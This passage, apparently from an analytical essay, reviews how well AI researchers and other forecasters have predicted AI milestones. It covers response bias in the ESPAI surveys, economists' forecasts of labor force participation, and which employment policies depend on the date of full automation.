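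There is also a dispute about human help with Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's own tools, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumors of a solution. The company said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had improved its models. A strict grader might hesitate over this, but that would hardly make a forecast of 2050 accurate.

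A related task was to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The 2016 panel expected this to take 50 years, and the 2023 respondents expected 22. Levermore gave the 2016 forecast a nearly perfect mark, but only because nothing of the kind had happened by 2023. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how a research version of Claude, asked to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, failed but improved a longstanding result on a related question. Torres mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. AI now seems to prove such theorems routinely. It is less clear whether it also chooses them well enough to meet the definition, but the forecast of 2045 already looks far too late.

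Physical work has gone differently. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house, unaided, within 17 years, about a decade sooner than they expected a machine to be able to solve a Millennium problem. The mathematics came first, and no robot is known to have wired a house on its own.

The 2016 panel's forecast of 2021 or 2022 for folding laundry was too early, since Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that machines had not yet met the milestone. The 2022 panel's date, 2027, has not arrived. The definition is stricter than many demonstrations of folding robots suggest, because the machine must fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee.

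### Other forecasters

AI researchers may know their subject well and still forecast poorly, so practiced forecasters are a useful comparison. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a website where people make scored forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance and did worse than the site's forecasts do on average, even though the tournament offered prize money.

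Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no overall bias toward predicting fast or slow progress, because opposite errors averaged out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Some of the questions about computing power and papers had little to do with AI. The computing figures, for instance, came mostly from supercomputers that run scientific simulations.

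In late 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and the 2026 forecast meant about two. Three extra problems are weak evidence that the forecast was off by five years. However, the institute had found that experts also expected too little progress on three other benchmarks, as did superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

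LEAP experts seem to have been too cautious again in the spring of 2026. They forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answer as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the test, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast was not yet wrong, but most of the predicted increase had already happened with more than seven months of the year left.

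Forecasters did not do much better on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

People who expect very fast progress have a better short-term record. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 volunteers, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on one, a test of software repairs. On one of the benchmarks they underestimated, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. Even this group expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The volunteers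 were mostly junior and were recruited through a newsletter and social media, so their forecasts are little evidence about AI researchers in general.

### From single tasks to all work

On digital tasks, researchers' recent errors have mostly come from expecting progress too late. Their forecasts for text, code and mathematics were off by a few years in 2022, and those for the hardest mathematics were off by more than two decades in 2023. Games are an exception, though perhaps only because laboratories lost interest in them. The evidence on physical tasks is much thinner. One forecast about laundry was too early, and another about wiring can't be graded before 2040 unless a robot can do the task sooner.

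If the forecasts for digital work have been too late, a government that discounts them should expect automation of that work sooner, which undercuts critics who cite the record as a reason to wait. That is not by itself a reason to expect HLMI sooner, because HLMI covers every task and its date depends on the last one to be automated. A machine that proves theorems twenty years earlier than forecast brings HLMI no closer if robots still can't wire a house, unless AI also speeds up robotics research. The Navier–Stokes proof took millions of dollars' worth of computing, which the survey's task allowed, but HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than people.

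Accurate forecasts about single tasks are also weak evidence of good judgment about full automation. When Epoch AI compared volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, the two groups forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. People can agree on next year's test scores and still differ by decades about full automation, because they disagree about how much the tests measure. Predicting when full automation will arrive also requires knowing which tasks AI will learn to do last, and the 2022 panel was especially bad at this. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which its members expected AI to learn the tasks and the actual order.

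## Who answered, what they know about labor markets and what policy needs, 2022 to 2026

The ESPAI's response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses replied. Rates this low allow for large non-response bias, which arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. If 15% of those invited respond and half of them hold some view, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the others agree, to 92.5%, if all of them do.

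The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme. If half of respondents hold the view, and people with the view were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, then 40% of those invited hold it. If they were three times as likely to respond, 25% do. Even with a bias that severe, a large minority of the field would hold the view.

### Who stayed away

In online discussions of the 2023 results, critics suspected that researchers who worry about AI were more likely to answer, and noted that some medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar doubts among researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who fear an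 AI catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard.

These critics focused mainly on the questions about human extinction, not those about jobs. The same bias would also affect the forecast dates if researchers who worry about extinction expect powerful AI sooner. They may, but that is a guess.

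AI Impacts tried to attract respondents regardless of their opinions. According to its page on the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it first offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so it extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest partway through. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing.

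In her AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace also checked whether people with a strong interest in the subject had produced the extinction figure. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that interest in the subject didn't drive the extinction figure, but it doesn't show that the HLMI dates would also stay the same. The vague invitation also protects the dates less well against selection bias, because it concealed the extinction questions but announced that the survey was about AI progress. A researcher tired of bold predictions on that subject could have deleted the email.

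For a broader check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Most groups had responded at similar rates, but people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, which fits Mitchell's guess.

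Such differences bias the results only if the groups also give different answers. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share of the HLMI respondents whose background is known from about 39% to about 46%. This would move the average date earlier by less than a year, which does not help the critics' case. Citation counts made no significant difference to the HLMI dates, but that comparison divided only about 230 people into four groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of several years.

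All these checks rely on traits that anyone can look up, such as job, country and number of citations, so they cannot detect whether researchers who answered hold different opinions from researchers with the same traits who didn't. Grace also defends the 15% response rate as normal, citing an analysis that expected about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. That is a fair defense of how AI Impacts ran the survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. AI Impacts could test for bias directly by picking a few hundred non-respondents at random and pursuing them with larger payments and phone calls until most of them answer.

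### What a feasibility date leaves out

Even with a perfect response rate, the respondents would all be AI researchers. Grace and colleagues concede that these respondents may lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI", but this concession concerns only forecasts of AI itself. The survey's forecasts do not cover wages or employment. In one of the closest questions, respondents rated how much concern people should have about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. 47% considered this an important concern, but they gave no date or probability for it.

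Even when a machine could do a job, several things can delay or prevent a worker from losing it. The employer has to install the machine, reorganize the work around it and deal with its mistakes. The law may require a licensed person to do the job. Workers may stay competitive for longer by accepting lower pay, a loss that employment figures don't show. Lower prices may also increase demand. If a machine halves the labor needed for each unit of output and customers buy two and a half times as much, employment rises by a quarter. People may keep the work in which they have a comparative advantage, as Simon expected.

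Which of these matters most depends on the policy. The cost of unemployment benefits depends on how many people lose their jobs and how long they search for new ones, so adoption and demand are crucial. People planning a retraining program need to know which occupations will still have openings. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to worse jobs, depends on what happens to wages. A labor ministry can learn little about any of this from the date when machines could do every job, and serious job losses could begin long before then.

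### Asking economists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, based on a description of each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI counted as having a capability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Participants then forecast the US economy for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming each scenario, which separated their views about AI progress from their views about its economic effects.

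The table gives the median forecasts. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Participation in 2050 | If AI progress is rapid | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
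| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists expected labor force participation to fall mostly for reasons other than AI, since they forecast 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow. They forecast 55.0% if progress is rapid, which is 4.2 percentage points lower. Among about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that difference is some 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

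Economists and AI experts disagreed more about growth than about participation. If progress was rapid, AI experts also expected 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%, and expected workers to receive 40% of economic output rather than 45%. But their participation forecasts were only one point apart, which weakens the objection that people who work on AI can't judge its effect on jobs. The similarity doesn't refute the objection, since these 52 experts were not the conference authors who answer the ESPAI. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts toward the past.

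Critics' objection to the ESPAI's response rate applies even more strongly to this study. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They then removed 26 who didn't meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, though the questions were about the United States. Only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made the participation forecasts more extreme. In the study's favor, participants spent an average of eight hours on it and explained their reasoning, whereas AI Impacts estimated that the ESPAI took about 16 minutes.

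*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that published estimates of AI's economic effects differ so widely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. Karger and colleagues tested a similar idea by breaking down the variance in the economists' forecasts. For labor force participation in 2030, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 11.6% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for only 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. So even if economists knew how capable AI would be in 2030, they would still disagree about jobs.

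The 2050 figures, 39.7% and 0.2%, are less convincing because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may have very different expectations for AI in 2050, and this method counts that difference as a disagreement about economics.

The economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by progress in capabilities. The comparison is a good one, though it may not hold fully, because AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work needed to adopt it.

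If they are right, mass job losses would come well after full automation becomes feasible. Governments would still have reason to start early, because they are slow organizations too. Rewriting the rules of unemployment insurance and replacing the computer systems that pay it can take years. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that institutions need serious reform.

### From unreliable forecasts to inaction

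In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They held that a government acting on a probability must be able to justify it to the people the policy burdens. Forecasters can justify a probability with similar past events, a theory or a record of good forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that none of these works for extinction caused by AI. They also doubted that surveys like the ESPAI solve the problem, since averaging many guesses doesn't remove a bias the respondents share.

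Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, and much of it is weaker when applied to jobs. Economists have studied what happened to workers in similar past events, such as the mechanization of farming and the closure of factories. They also have theory, although Karger and colleagues note that standard models leave the short-run effect on employment open. Track records are more useful for jobs too. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that, using Brier scores, it could take around a trillion forecasts to expose someone who never gives a rare event less than a 1% chance. Forecasts of labor force participation in 2030 don't concern rare events, and anyone will be able to check them in a few years. For jobs, the argument applies best to full automation, which has no precedent.

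How much justification Narayanan and Kapoor demand also depends on what a policy costs and who pays. A ban on replacing workers with machines would impose large costs on firms and customers because of a disputed forecast. Better unemployment insurance is easier to defend, because people lose their jobs for many reasons. Even on extinction, they support some action, favoring policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

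Early dates remain possible even if the forecasts are unreliable, and the economists' answers also allow for them. On average, the economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, and they answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. If progress is rapid, their combined forecasts imply roughly a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation falls below 45% by 2050. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 2% chance of an enormous change in working life through rapid progress alone. Karger and colleagues conclude that "policymakers cannot simply plan for the median outcome".

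Still, a government cannot prepare for everything that might happen early, so it has to compare the probability with the cost of preparing. Suppose a measure prevents a given loss if full automation becomes feasible within twenty years and is useless otherwise. The measure is worth taking if the probability of that happening exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss. The median ESPAI answer was at least 30% for tasks but, in one format, only 2% for occupations. A measure costing a hundredth of the loss is worthwhile at either probability, while one costing half the loss would need a probability above 50%. If the measure costs a tenth of the loss, it is worthwhile at 30% but not at 2%, so the critics' objection about wording becomes decisive. Even this example favors the survey, because it assumes that feasibility leads to job losses.

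### Policies that do and don't need a date

Karger and colleagues asked participants about six policies, of which four deal directly with income or work.

| Policy | Main terms | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for two years | 72% | 79% |
| Unemployment insurance | 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 62% | 64% |
| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult | 37% | 48% |
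| Job guarantee | A federal job paying at least $15 an hour | 14% | 57% |

The case for introducing a basic income now in response to full automation depends heavily on when full automation becomes feasible. A basic income would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, and economists expected it to lower labor force participation by about two percentage points by 2030. If full automation became feasible only in the late 2040s, the country would have paid for two decades before the main reason for the policy applied. Some people support a basic income for other reasons, such as reducing poverty, and their case doesn't depend on a forecast of AI.

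Unemployment insurance depends much less on the date, since most of the spending comes only when people lose their jobs. Karger and colleagues also cite some evidence that helping displaced workers can pay off. In one study, Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, shortened unemployment by more than a quarter of a year on average, raised workers' total earnings by over $18,000 and paid for itself.

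The proposal covers only workers displaced by automation, and officials would struggle to identify them. Researchers have the same difficulty. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while a Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. Covering everyone who loses a job would avoid the problem but cost more. The proposal also relies on higher payroll taxes, which make people more expensive to employ and so give firms another reason to automate.

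Retraining requires someone to predict which jobs will last, though not exactly when automation will arrive. Economists were most confident of growth by 2030 in personal services, care work, health professions and the military. Several also warned that AI might advance faster than people can retrain.

A government could also prepare stronger measures and use them only if the labor market deteriorates. Karger and colleagues mention frameworks by the economist Anton Korinek and by Anthropic that match the response to the severity of disruption, from training grants to sovereign wealth funds. A legislature could turn such a framework into law by tying each step to a labor statistic. A rule based on the unemployment rate might never take effect, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Economists expected that if AI progressed rapidly, unemployment would be only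 6% in 2050, one point above their overall forecast, even as labor force participation fell to 55%. Participation among people aged 25 to 54 would be a better trigger, because population aging affects it less. Agencies would still need enough staff and working payment systems before the trigger was reached.
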